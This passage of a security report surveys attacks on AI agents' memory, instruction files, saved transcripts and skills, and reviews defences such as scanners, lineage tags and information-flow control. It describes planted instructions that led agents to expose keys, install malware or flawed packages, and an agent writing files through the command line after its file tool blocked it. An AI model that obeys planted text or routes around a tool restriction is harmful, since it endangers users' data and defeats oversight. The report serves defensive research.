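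How easily outside text gets into memory depends on who decides what to save. The systems in MemoryDojo automatically process a record of every finished session. OpenClaw's agent updates its own notes. When Ma and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it saved the attacker's claims every time in six of the eight combinations of attack and setting. By contrast, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, could not reliably use outside content to make Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent Codex change its trusted files. They tried this only in early exploration and give no success rate. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted content led the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about their users.

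### Cisco's attack on Claude Code's memory

An attacker who can run a program on the user's computer can change the agent's memory directly, without persuading the agent to save anything. Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code, which at the time loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, the instructions that shape how a model responds. A user asked Claude Code to set up a project and approved installing its software packages. One package overwrote the agent's memory for every project on the computer and changed a setting that added text to every prompt. The agent then recommended storing a secret key in the project's source code, without a security warning.

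The changes survived new sessions and reboots. According to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an April interview with one of the Cisco researchers, a single poisoned memory could also spread between users and subagents. The attacker got in through a malicious package, which can do plenty of damage without an agent. The poisoned memory let bad advice continue after the installation and come from an assistant the user trusted.

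Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code by removing user memories from the system prompt. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem, but gives no success rates from before or after the change. The notes still load, but with less authority. Li and colleagues tested version 2.1.289 and found that text saved in a memory file still reached the model in the next session. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the computer, including any scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

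### Instruction files

An instruction file loads at the start of a session, so an attacker who plants text in one doesn't depend on a search to retrieve it. Gadgil and colleagues planted instructions in files belonging to a fictional software engineer and ran each test ten times. One instruction, in a file that loads automatically, told the agent to add code that exposed a private login key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in eight runs and GPT-5.2 in three, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. Another instruction, in a file of project preferences, told the agent to install an outdated package with known security flaws. Opus complied in nine runs and GPT-5.5 in eight. The two stronger models rejected the obvious theft but usually followed the harmful instruction that looked like a normal project requirement.

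Refusing a planted instruction did not remove it from the file. In a test with three consecutive sessions, Opus never exposed the key, but the planted text was still there at the end of all ten runs. When Opus noticed a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card, it usually warned the user and offered to delete the rule rather than deleting it without asking. This leaves the user in control of the file, but a later session, perhaps with a weaker model, may load the rule without the warning. If the agent deleted suspicious text automatically, it could remove a rule that the user wanted.

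One session's work can also make a planted instruction more convincing to the next. Haiku exposed the key in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later sessions. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the first session's code, which was already in the project and made the same request look normal.

### A file in a Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an instruction file found on a customer's computer. Forever sells agent-monitoring software, which had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The firm traced the instruction to install it to a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes. Several coding agents read a file with this name when a user starts them in the folder that contains it. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner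 kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has done so since September if the folder has no instruction file of Claude Code's own type.

Nobody could establish how the file arrived. Forever showed that a website can save a file to Downloads without a click, but David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, notes that it is unknown whether an attacker used this route against the customer. For the file to take effect, the user also has to start an agent in that folder. Forever says about half of its customers run agents there, but David could not check this figure.

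Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that in the firm's own tests Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute. Forever wrote a different file for Claude Code, aimed at stealing a login token, and it worked about half the time. Because the two files had different goals, the rates are a poor comparison of the products. The Codex attack also changed settings for the whole computer, so that every later Codex session would run the attacker's command in any folder, even if the user had deleted the original file.

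### Resumed sessions

Many agents let a user resume an old session by reloading a saved transcript of the conversation. Li and colleagues added a forged entry to saved transcripts from Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. When the entry had the right format, each program loaded it as a message from the user in all eight runs. The programs ignored entries in the wrong format, so they checked an entry's format but not its origin. MOSAIC-Bench found that restoring a lost history can help some models recognise harmful work, but it could also give an agent a false record of what its user had said.

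An attacker needs access to the user's files to forge an entry. Li and colleagues measured whether the forged message reached the model but not whether the model obeyed it. The programs did not restore the old session's permission settings, so a forged message would not bring back permission to act without asking.

### Controls on loading and writing

One defence is to tell the model to distrust saved text, but the model receives that warning in the same way as the planted text. *Hidden in Memory* found that such warnings worked inconsistently across models and attacks. Other defences control which files load, who can change them or what the agent may do with them.

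**Asking before loading.** Codex follows an instruction file only in a folder it trusts, but Markovic explains that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Codex then also follows instruction files that arrive later. Asking again whenever an instruction file is new or has changed would close that gap, but it would interrupt the user more often. It would not help with ordinary documents, such as the introductory file that the agent acted on in the test The Hacker News describes. Claude Code's folder-trust warning does not cover that file.

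If instruction files are read-only for agents, a session that reads a malicious email can't save the email's instructions as a standing rule. But the user then has to record every correction by hand, and a file that was malicious when it arrived stays malicious. The restriction also has to cover every way of writing a file. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writing outside the project folder, but the model wrote the file through the command line in all five runs.

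ZoneClaw separates the user's policy, trusted notes and outside claims by trust level, a simple form of information-flow control. One part of the agent reads outside content and can save claims only as untrusted. The parts that plan and act use only the policy and trusted notes. A gatekeeper promotes a claim to the trusted notes if the claim is consistent with the notes already there.

Ma and colleagues compared ZoneClaw with four other defences using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In half of the 120 tests, the attack added a hidden action, such as copying emails to an outsider. In the other half, it sent the agent to a false source, which made the user's task fail by definition. The last column therefore covers only the hidden-action tests.

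| Defence | Method | Successful attacks (of 120) | User's tasks completed (of 60) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 97 | 59 |
| MELON | Repeats the work with the user's request hidden | 97 | 59 |
| Watcher | Monitors what the agent writes to memory | 82 | 56 |
| ClawGuard | Checks actions before they happen | 72 | 50 |
| PrivSep | Separates reading outside content from acting | 60 | 52 |
| ZoneClaw | Separates memory by trust level | 0 | 55 |

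Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 to 6. It also stopped all 30 attacks that researchers designed with knowledge of its structure. The comparison with other defences probably favours ZoneClaw, because its developers ran the tests and had to adapt those defences to saved memory.

In these tests, the gatekeeper promoted all three harmless facts in each of 30 runs and never promoted the attacker's instruction. Telling them apart may be harder in real work, because a genuine but surprising instruction, such as a supplier's new payment address, could look much like an attack. The gatekeeper would then have to wait for the user to confirm the instruction.

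**Review and expiry.** A system can check memories before saving them, but *MemPoison* (2026) found that these checks are much less effective when the attack is less direct. Some memories are harmful only in combination with others, or only when a later task triggers them. Expiry would limit how long a planted note lasts, but an agent that copies the note may give the copy a new date. Similarly, when Li and colleagues deleted a memory file, its text remained in the session transcript. MemoryDojo tests neither review nor expiry, so their effect on the rates it reports is unknown.

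All of these controls can make memory less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. In MemoryDojo's tests with a long history of ordinary conversations, A-MEM and Memora answered the most questions about that history correctly, at 77% and 75%. The attack also succeeded in a larger share of later tasks with these two than with any other system tested.

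## Scanning files for harmful content

A scanner examines what a file contains, so it can stop a harmful script or plan whoever wrote it and whichever session opens it. Restricting who can change a file does not help when the attacker created it. Scanners are good at recognising finished malware but much worse at recognising the plain data and ordinary-looking code that a decomposition attack leaves in the artifact store.

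### From a saved file to a verdict

When an agent asks its harness to save a script it has written, the harness can pass the script to a scanner first, and do so again when a later session opens it. The second check is useful because the script may have changed or someone may have identified it as malware in the meantime.

The scanner usually starts with the test that needs the least computation, which is comparing the file with known signatures. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents, and looks for it in a database of known malware. It can also search for telltale strings and check whether the script installs a blocklisted package. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), VirusTotal, a Google service, combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines and website reputation services.

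Code analysis can find harmful code that nobody has catalogued. A scanner reads a script without running it and looks for risky operations, such as opening a password file. A more thorough analysis checks whether the script could send the password to an outside address. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) points out that code analysis can only infer what a program would do.

The scanner can run a program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records the processes it starts, the files it changes and the connections it opens. Skills need an agent to carry out their instructions, so Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, had Claude Opus 4.8 try each one for up to five minutes. They told the model to skip dangerous steps but record them, because even a skipped step can reveal what a skill was meant to do. A run without incident is weak evidence that a file is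 safe, because harmful code can stay dormant until a particular date or event.

Finally, the scanner can pass the file to a guard model to read and label. This is the only one of the four methods suited to a plan or note written in ordinary prose. A plan that openly describes a theft is easy to label. Once the model has labeled the file, the harness saves it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

The weekly file would probably pass all four tests. It matches no known malware and contains no code to analyse or run. A guard model would find customer details but probably wouldn't flag them, because the company's staff handle those every day.

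### What scanners find and what they flag by mistake

Most of the recent tests use skills, which people share publicly. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public skill collection. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks, and a language model generated most of the others. The table gives results for some of the scanners.

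| Scanner | Main method | Malicious skills detected (%) | Benign skills flagged (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | Signatures and reputation | 21.6 | 0.1 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7 | 2.1 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Fixed rules | 35.6 | 9.6 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 92.7 | 36.6 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6 | 15.5 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 98.4 | 23.4 |
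| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 12.9 | 0.2 |

The scanners that used a language model to read instructions and code together found far more of the malicious skills than the other scanners. They also flagged many popular skills that legitimately install software, run commands or ask for login tokens. Llama Guard 3 did poorly, probably because its developers built it to judge conversations rather than software packages.

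Scanners' detection rates vary widely by type of attack. VirusTotal detected 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole login details. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of those in written instructions, but only 35.8% of the skills that inserted false or biased content into an agent's answers. Liao and colleagues' study of tampered skills showed that false content can do real damage across sessions.

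Plugins, the programs an agent calls as tools, pose a similar problem. In *MalTool* (2026), VirusTotal flagged none of the benign plugins, but other scanners flagged many. Two of the researchers inspected 200 randomly chosen plugins that one of those scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any.

### Why published rates differ so much

Three studies tested Cisco's scanner without its language model and obtained very different results. Guo and colleagues found that it detected 35.6% of malicious skills and flagged 9.6% of benign ones. Truong-Le and colleagues found rates of 91% and 55%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported 2.5% and 1.1% on *MaliciousSkillBench*, a separate benchmark that combines several public collections.

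Much of the difference probably comes from how each study used the scanner. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only serious alerts and scanned only each skill's main instruction file. The studies also tested different skills. A detection rate therefore means little without the alert threshold and a description of the test files.

Scanners can also learn patterns from their training examples that don't indicate harm. Wang and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources. On skills from new sources, it still detected 95.6% of the malicious ones but flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. It had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of malice.

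A developer's own test can hide this weakness. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduces SkillFortify, which detected 92.6% of malicious skills and flagged none of 270 benign ones in its developers' synthetic test. When Wang and colleagues tested SkillFortify, they measured 25.3% detection and 49.9% false positives. The SkillFortify paper acknowledges that its benign examples were unusually easy to classify, because real skills routinely run programs and connect to the internet.

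### Combining several methods

Using more scanners does not necessarily improve results. Guo and colleagues paired tools that scan software packages with tools that detect prompt injection. When an alert from either tool was enough to flag a skill, several pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly every benign one. When both tools had to agree, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught at most about 5% of malicious skills.

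Truong-Le and colleagues had more success when one system of language models weighed all the evidence. Using only the skill's contents, the system detected 68% of malicious skills and flagged 35% of benign ones. With evidence from the sandbox and code analysis, it detected 85% and flagged 8%. Most of the improvement came from the sandbox. Code analysis alone made the system raise too few alerts, and detection fell to 35%. The test included only 60 benign skills, so the 8% is five skills wrongly flagged.

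*SkillGate* (2026) describes a method that reduces the number of files a language model has to judge by first selecting files with a word filter. The method detected 76.9% of malicious files. Over three runs, it flagged 26 of 1,500 benign files at least once. That false positive rate is lower than the one Truong-Le and colleagues found, but the two studies used different files.

### Harmless parts and missing context

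A part of a harmful project may contain nothing harmful. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse across sessions, gives the examples of a login page and code that sends email. Each is ordinary, but someone could use them together to steal passwords. For the same reason, guard models labelled about 97% of the separate requests in DecompBench as benign.

The same code can also serve both attack and defence, as with hacking toolkits built for authorised security tests. Harmless office tools raise the same difficulty, because many useful skills are meant to move data to another service. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files and another that connects to the user's health data. ClawHub's automated review rated both clean, but NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner that looks for risky capabilities, gave both a risk score of 100. Across the collection,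 SkillSpector flagged data exfiltration in 2.9% of the skills that the review rated clean and 3.9% of those it rated suspicious.

In other cases, the evidence is in a file that the scanner does not receive. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a supposed troubleshooting skill that steals login details. Its instructions, settings and code are in separate files, and no single file shows the theft. A scanner might detect that one file reads a password and another uploads a folder, but classify both as normal for troubleshooting.

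Sometimes the missing evidence is outside the project's files. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's review judged malicious, 50 had raised no alert from VirusTotal, SkillSpector or a code scanner. The review judged those 50 by their origin and other background information. A lineage tag could supply some of that information for files that agents make.

### One file, a project, or a file with its request

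A tool that scans a whole project can follow data from one file to another. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, measured this on accidental security flaws. Snyk's own code analyser found 40 of 46 flaws contained in a single file and 49 of 62 that crossed files. Claude Code with Opus 5 found 32 of the single-file flaws and 53 of those that crossed files. These results suggest that flaws that cross files need not be much harder to find when the tool has the whole project.

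The tools performed worst on five flaws in which data passed from a server program to a web page. Snyk's analyser found none of them, and Claude Code found two. A malicious project can be spread across parts that differ even more, such as written instructions, settings and code. Unlike with accidental flaws, its makers may also try to hide how the parts connect.

Scanning for dangerous combinations of skills requires many more checks than scanning each skill alone. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 651 ClawHub skills that had each passed a check of their capabilities. These formed 211,575 pairs, and the researchers' scanner flagged 22.25% of them for risky combinations of capabilities, such as one skill that could read files and another that could send data out. Based on a human review of a sample, the researchers estimated that only 18% of the flagged combinations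 were real risks.

Even a real risk may depend more on the agent than on the skills, because the model can still refuse to do what the skills make possible. In a control experiment, the researchers repeated an explicitly harmful request with different skills installed. The model complied most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 attempts.

A scanner can also assess a file along with the request that uses it. In the weekly file example, a guard model would then receive the customer details and the outside address together. These would not show whether anyone had approved the delivery, but they would be a reason to check.

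Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's defence against questions about weapons of mass destruction, applies the same idea to conversations. Its first version, a single classifier, was harder to defeat than the older pair of filters but needed 50% more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a two-stage version that needs less. In the first stage, a linear probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes, checks every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to the second stage, a separate guard model.

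In a month-long trial on real Claude traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The original Constitutional Classifiers had refused 0.38%. They had also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new version used about a fortieth as much computing power as the single classifier that judged answers in context. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat it over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. No single method obtained detailed answers to all eight of their target questions.

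The 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on false positives, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful. A scanner of office files or code is unlikely to have the same rate, because scripts that read passwords and send data are common in everyday work, while questions about making chemical weapons are rare.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful files are rare. Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 100 are harmful. A scanner that detects 90% of harmful files will find 90 of them. If it also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless files, it will raise about 5,000 false alarms. The share of alerts that are right is

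90 / (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

Detecting all 100 harmful files would raise that share only to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to about 15%, so a company with too many alerts gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few harmful files. At the original false positive rate, an analyst spending five minutes on each alert would need more than 400 hours.

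Real collections of skills have a similar problem. At least one of three scanners flagged 52.8% of the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues studied, while ClawHub's review classified 0.3% as malicious. Many of the alerts were warnings about what a skill could do, not findings that it was malicious, but a company that blocked every flagged skill would lose more than half the collection.

Scanning works better when operators set the alert threshold to suit the number of files. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a test on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, using a scanner tuned to a false positive rate of 0.1%. Over 37 days, the scanner checked 91,949 packages. Each day it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms, so more than half of its alerts were right. This was partly because malicious packages were at least ten times as common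 as the harmful files in the example above.

The same researchers tuned the scanner to a 10% false positive rate for a large software company. That rate would be unworkable for all of PyPI, but the company used only 1,596 packages and had to check an average of 1.24 false alarms a day. A business could likewise use a strict scanner for the few instruction files that load automatically and a more lenient one for everything else.

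### Six chances to notice an attack

An attacker who splits a task gives a scanner several chances to find something. In DecompBench, the average task had six parts, and the guard models flagged about 3% of parts. If each part has a 3% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance that at least one raises an alert is

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

The scanner would flag no part of the other 83% of attacks. Results for parts of the same task are also unlikely to be independent. If a guard model accepts one neutrally worded database request, it will probably accept the next one too, so the chance of catching an attack could be lower than 17%. If the model always flags either all six parts or none, the chance is only 3%.

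Honest work can also trigger alerts, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps or files scanned. If the guard model also flagged 3% of ordinary requests, an honest job with six steps would have the same 17% chance of an alert, so an alert would not help distinguish attackers from honest users. Even at a 0.5% false positive rate, a project with 100 harmless files has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

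An alert on one part doesn't reveal the whole task either. An analyst who receives a flagged database query may reasonably clear it unless they can also find the other five parts.

### Scanning as one layer

Koc and colleagues argue for several layers because the ClawHub scanners rarely agreed. Most of the flagged skills (81.9%) triggered only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the review judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on one scanner, especially as the scanners examine different things. It doesn't prove that each scanner found real threats that the others missed, because some alerts were surely wrong and the review used the scanners' results in reaching its verdicts.

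The simplest layers need little computation. A hash lookup takes a fraction of a second, and a linear probe adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run a model. But only an organisation with access to the model's internal activity can use a probe, so most companies that buy an agent would need a separate guard model. The slower methods are better suited to checking a new skill before installation than to checking every saved file. Truong-Le and colleagues' system took a median of more than five minutes per skill when it used only the skill's contents.

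File scanners also work regardless of which AI vendor's model an attacker uses, because a known piece of malware has the same signature whether Claude, an open model or a person wrote it. Switching to a model without safeguards, as one attacker in the Cisco Talos study did, would not help get a known malicious file past a scanner on a victim's computer. Scanning is less useful for files that stay on the attacker's own machines, where the attacker can turn the scanner off.

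Scanners can make attacks less effective even when they fail to stop them. Cunningham and colleagues examined two jailbreaks that evaded the older classifiers by breaking up requests and disguising the answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who has to disguise the work to get past a filter may therefore get much worse help from the model.

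## Recording where a file came from

The text of the weekly file doesn't show a scanner or a new session who asked for the file, who may have it or what it was for. A provenance record supplies those facts from outside the file, so it is the most direct remedy for a lost history. But it includes only what somebody recorded, and it works only if it stays with the file.

### Lineage tags

Lin and colleagues suggest attaching a lineage tag to a file each time an agent writes one. The tag would record the session, the user request that led to the file and the role of the agent that wrote it. When a later session read the file, the monitor would also receive the tag, so it would have some information about earlier sessions without having to read them. It could then raise an alarm if a session combined files whose original purposes did not fit together.

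Lin and colleagues outlined this idea but did not build it. They left open how much storage the tags would need and how often the tags would flag harmless work that crosses sessions.

The software has to keep the tag outside the file's own text, where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise an attacker could type a false tag into a document, much as researchers testing resumed sessions added forged user messages to saved transcripts.

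The proposed tag also doesn't record refusals, because a refused request usually produces no file to tag. If someone asks an agent for customer data to sell, is refused, and then asks for an ordinary summary, the summary's tag records only the second request. To pass on the refusal, the company would need a separate log of refusals that the monitor could look up by session.

### The weekly file with tags

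In the example of the weekly file, a tag would change what the monitor receives on Thursday.

| Step | Monitor receives without tags | Monitor also receives with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the agent saves the summary | A request for an internal summary | Nothing yet, but the store writes the tag |
| Thursday: the agent attaches the file | A file name and an outside address | Monday's session, the agent's role and the request to summarise customer records for the sales team |

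The company could then have the monitor hold any message to an outside address if an attached file's tag mentions customer records, unless the tag also names someone who approved the release. This rule would hold Thursday's email. It works equally well against a thief and an employee who thought the file held sales figures, because it doesn't depend on intent. The store has to count attaching a file as reading it, since an agent can attach a file without opening it.

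In this version, the tag mentions customer records only because Monday's employee did. If the employee had asked for a summary of "table 7" instead, the rule would not have matched. A tag that also listed the databases and files the agent had used would be much harder to defeat with careful wording.

The same rule would stop some legitimate work. Suppose one session prepares a monthly account statement for each customer and another emails each statement to the customer it describes. Every statement comes from customer records and goes to an outside address, and no manager approves them individually, so a company with 5,000 customers would have 5,000 emails held each month.

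Lin and colleagues' test of whether the purposes are compatible might let the statements through, since preparing and sending them are plainly parts of one job. But a model would have to judge that. The test might also block a summary that a colleague made for the sales team, even though an outside auditor is now entitled to receive it.

### Labels and rules for combining them

Information-flow control makes the decision with fixed rules instead. Each piece of data has a label, a rule combines the labels when an agent combines the data, and the software checks the combined label before the agent acts. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of provenance in agents, traces the approach to 1970s computer security research. The approach is attractive here mainly because what influenced an action can make it unsafe, even if its content looks harmless.

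*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a system that gives data two labels. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether an untrusted source, such as a web page or a stranger's email, could have contributed to it.

When an agent combines two documents, only people who could read both may read the result. If sales and support staff may read the customer records, and sales and finance staff may read the price list, the readers of a report based on both are

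{sales, support} ∩ {sales, finance} = {sales}

A mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Before an agent sends anything, a policy can require that every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. Another can require that no untrusted data influenced the decision to act.

The reader check stops Thursday's email, because the outside address is not on the list that the summary inherited from the customer records. It also handles the monthly statements better than the simple rule did, because each customer may read their own record and can therefore receive a statement based on it. But the session has to prepare each statement separately. If it loads everyone's records together, the combined list contains only staff, and the check blocks every statement.

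The reader check matters far more than the trust check when the user is dishonest. FIDES assumes that user messages are trustworthy, so a person who splits a harmful task into ordinary requests always passes the trust check. Costa and colleagues explain that a company using the trust check alone would treat a forbidden disclosure as intentional if the request came from a trusted context. That assumption is reasonable unless the user is dishonest, such as an employee stealing data.

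### Security and lost work

A simple agent that follows these rules can no longer send messages once it reads an untrusted email, because everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email under a name that the main model can refer to without reading the text. If the task needs a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the email and stores the summary under another name. The main model can then send the summary, because its decision to send did not depend on the email.

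When the main model needs information from untrusted text, FIDES can restrict the separate model to a yes or no answer. An attacker can influence that answer but can't fit new instructions into it, so a policy may reasonably let the agent act on it.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, the test environment that Lin and colleagues adapted. Attacks got through when the checks were turned off, so the extra structure does not protect the agent by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer, a drop that reflects only the added complexity and leaves out any tasks that the checks would block.

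CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. A model turns the user's request into a program before receiving any outside data, so text in an email can't add a step. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL's labels track which sources contributed to a value and which components may read it. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

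Part of that loss comes from planning before seeing any tool output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, points out that the model has to write the code that processes a tool's output without having seen that output. Developers therefore have to describe the format of every output in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the result.

ELBA, a 2026 successor described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), lets the agent plan as it goes but requires it to write its actions in Haskell, a programming language that can reject forbidden actions before a program runs. In one example, an agent may add references to a bibliography only if they come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can sort and filter the references freely, but the file-writing function accepts only references fetched from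 DBLP. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, ELBA completed more tasks than CaMeL across a range of models and attack settings. However, the rule applies only while the program runs. The finished bibliography is ordinary text, so a later session needs some other record of where it came from.

AgentDojo's attacks test whether planted text can hijack an agent. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how these systems would handle a user who splits up a harmful task, except where the reader check applies to the data involved.

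### Checking a whole plan

An agent can also split a harmful task by itself. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied business requests that a planning agent breaks into three steps for other agents. In one case, a user asks for live customer figures that the board can read on personal devices. The plan extracts the customer records, reformats them and publishes them to an outside service. Each step is routine, but together they break the company's rule on sharing personal data.

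Of 14 such requests, 10 (71%) produced a plan that broke a policy under the study's definition. The researchers then tried two checks on the whole plan before any agent acted. One was a set of data-flow rules, such as flagging a plan that retrieves many records and sends data outside. The other was a language model that compared the plan with the company's policy. Together, the checks caught all 10 plans and flagged none of eight harmless ones.

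The perfect detection rate is partly a result of the method. A plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the language model judged it unsafe, so that model was bound to detect every confirmed attack. The data-flow rules played no part in this definition, so their detection rate is a fairer measure. They caught 9 of the 10 confirmed attacks and also flagged none of the harmless plans.

The steps were also easier to detect than the paper's summary suggests. Ahad and colleagues write that every step passed six families of safety classifier, but one of the six flagged 16 of the 42 steps. It was a poor detector, since it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless steps. More importantly, a language model that examined the steps for violations found at least one suspicious step in each of the 14 plans. Better judgement of single steps might therefore have caught some of these attacks, though this may not hold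 for a more carefully divided task.

Fourteen scenarios can show that the problem exists and that a check on the whole plan can sometimes catch it, but they can't establish how common the problem is. The researchers had a model write requests designed to break a policy, so the 14 are not a random sample. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval around 71% would run from about 42% to 92%. The eight harmless plans are an even weaker basis for estimating a false positive rate. A checker that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the eight.

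These plans also existed in one place before the work began. When a person spreads the steps across sessions, a monitor has no complete plan to check, and the data-flow rules would need tags to connect data retrieved in one session with its delivery in a later one.

### Signed records

A label is useful only if an attacker can't change it. A digital signature helps with this. The author signs a record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

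Software companies already use signed records of where files came from. In-toto, an open-source framework, records each step in making a program, with signed statements of what went in and what came out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of assurance for such records. At the higher levels, the build service signs the record, so developers can't simply write their own. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed history to photos, videos and documents. The history can include the tool that made the file and later edits.

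A valid record of any of these kinds shows where a file came from or that nobody has altered it, but not that the file is harmless. A phishing program can have a perfect SLSA record if someone built it on a well-run service. If the company's agent signed the weekly file on Monday, the signature would still be valid on Thursday while the file was being sent to a thief.

Signatures have a further weakness when an agent writes the files. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an agent that reads an attacker's text, summarises it and signs the summary as its own. The signature is genuine, but it hides that the content came from the attacker. According to the paper, FIDES would not catch this either, because it does not carry its labels into what the agent saves.

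The MemLineage system signs each saved note and links it to the notes and documents that influenced it. If a chain of strong links connects a note to an untrusted source, the agent may still read the note but may not use it to justify a sensitive action, such as a payment. In a simulation without real models, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory poisoning, and MemLineage stopped all three. In a test with a real model that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, attacks succeeded in all six banking cases with no defence or with signatures alone, and in none with MemLineage. An ordinary attack succeeded against the undefended agent in only one of the six cases, so the benefit for a well-trained model could be much smaller.

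The difficult part is deciding which links are strong. MemLineage gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 and passes on the untrusted label only if the weight is above a threshold. In one simulation, the first link had a weight of 0.9, and each further rewriting multiplied the weight by 0.7. The fifth link then had a weight of

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

With a threshold of 0.30, a note would keep its label through four rewritings and lose it at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou therefore recommend a threshold of 0.10 or less for chains of that length. A lower threshold is safer, but it also adds the label to notes that contain very little from the untrusted source.

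### Watermarks in code

A watermark puts evidence of origin into the content itself. As a model writes, the software slightly favours certain words according to a secret key. Someone with the key can later count those words and estimate whether the model wrote the text. Unlike a tag, the watermark survives when the text is copied into a new file.

Code is hard to watermark because the rules of a programming language often leave the model only one correct choice. Renaming variables, reformatting the program or asking another model to rewrite it can weaken the watermark further. Even a clear watermark usually identifies only the model or service that wrote the code, so a monitor would still need to know which session the code came from and what the user wanted. An attacker who runs an open model can also turn the watermark off.

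### A pinned plugin that nobody checked

A provenance record protects people only if a program checks the file against it. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in four popular coding agents, which had skipped this check.

Companies that install plugins often review one version and pin it by recording its commit hash, an identifier calculated from the code and its history. If the developer later adds something malicious, the new version has a different hash, so the pin should keep it out. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, which the agent then installed while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the reviewed version. The code ran with the user's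 access to files and systems.

The review was genuine and the recorded hash was correct, so a company could have followed its security process in full and still installed malicious code. AIR argues that a plugin marketplace could not fully fix the problem, because the agent on the user's computer determines which code the pin refers to. AIR sells plugin security products and says its customers were unaffected, so it has a commercial interest in the flaw being seen as severe.

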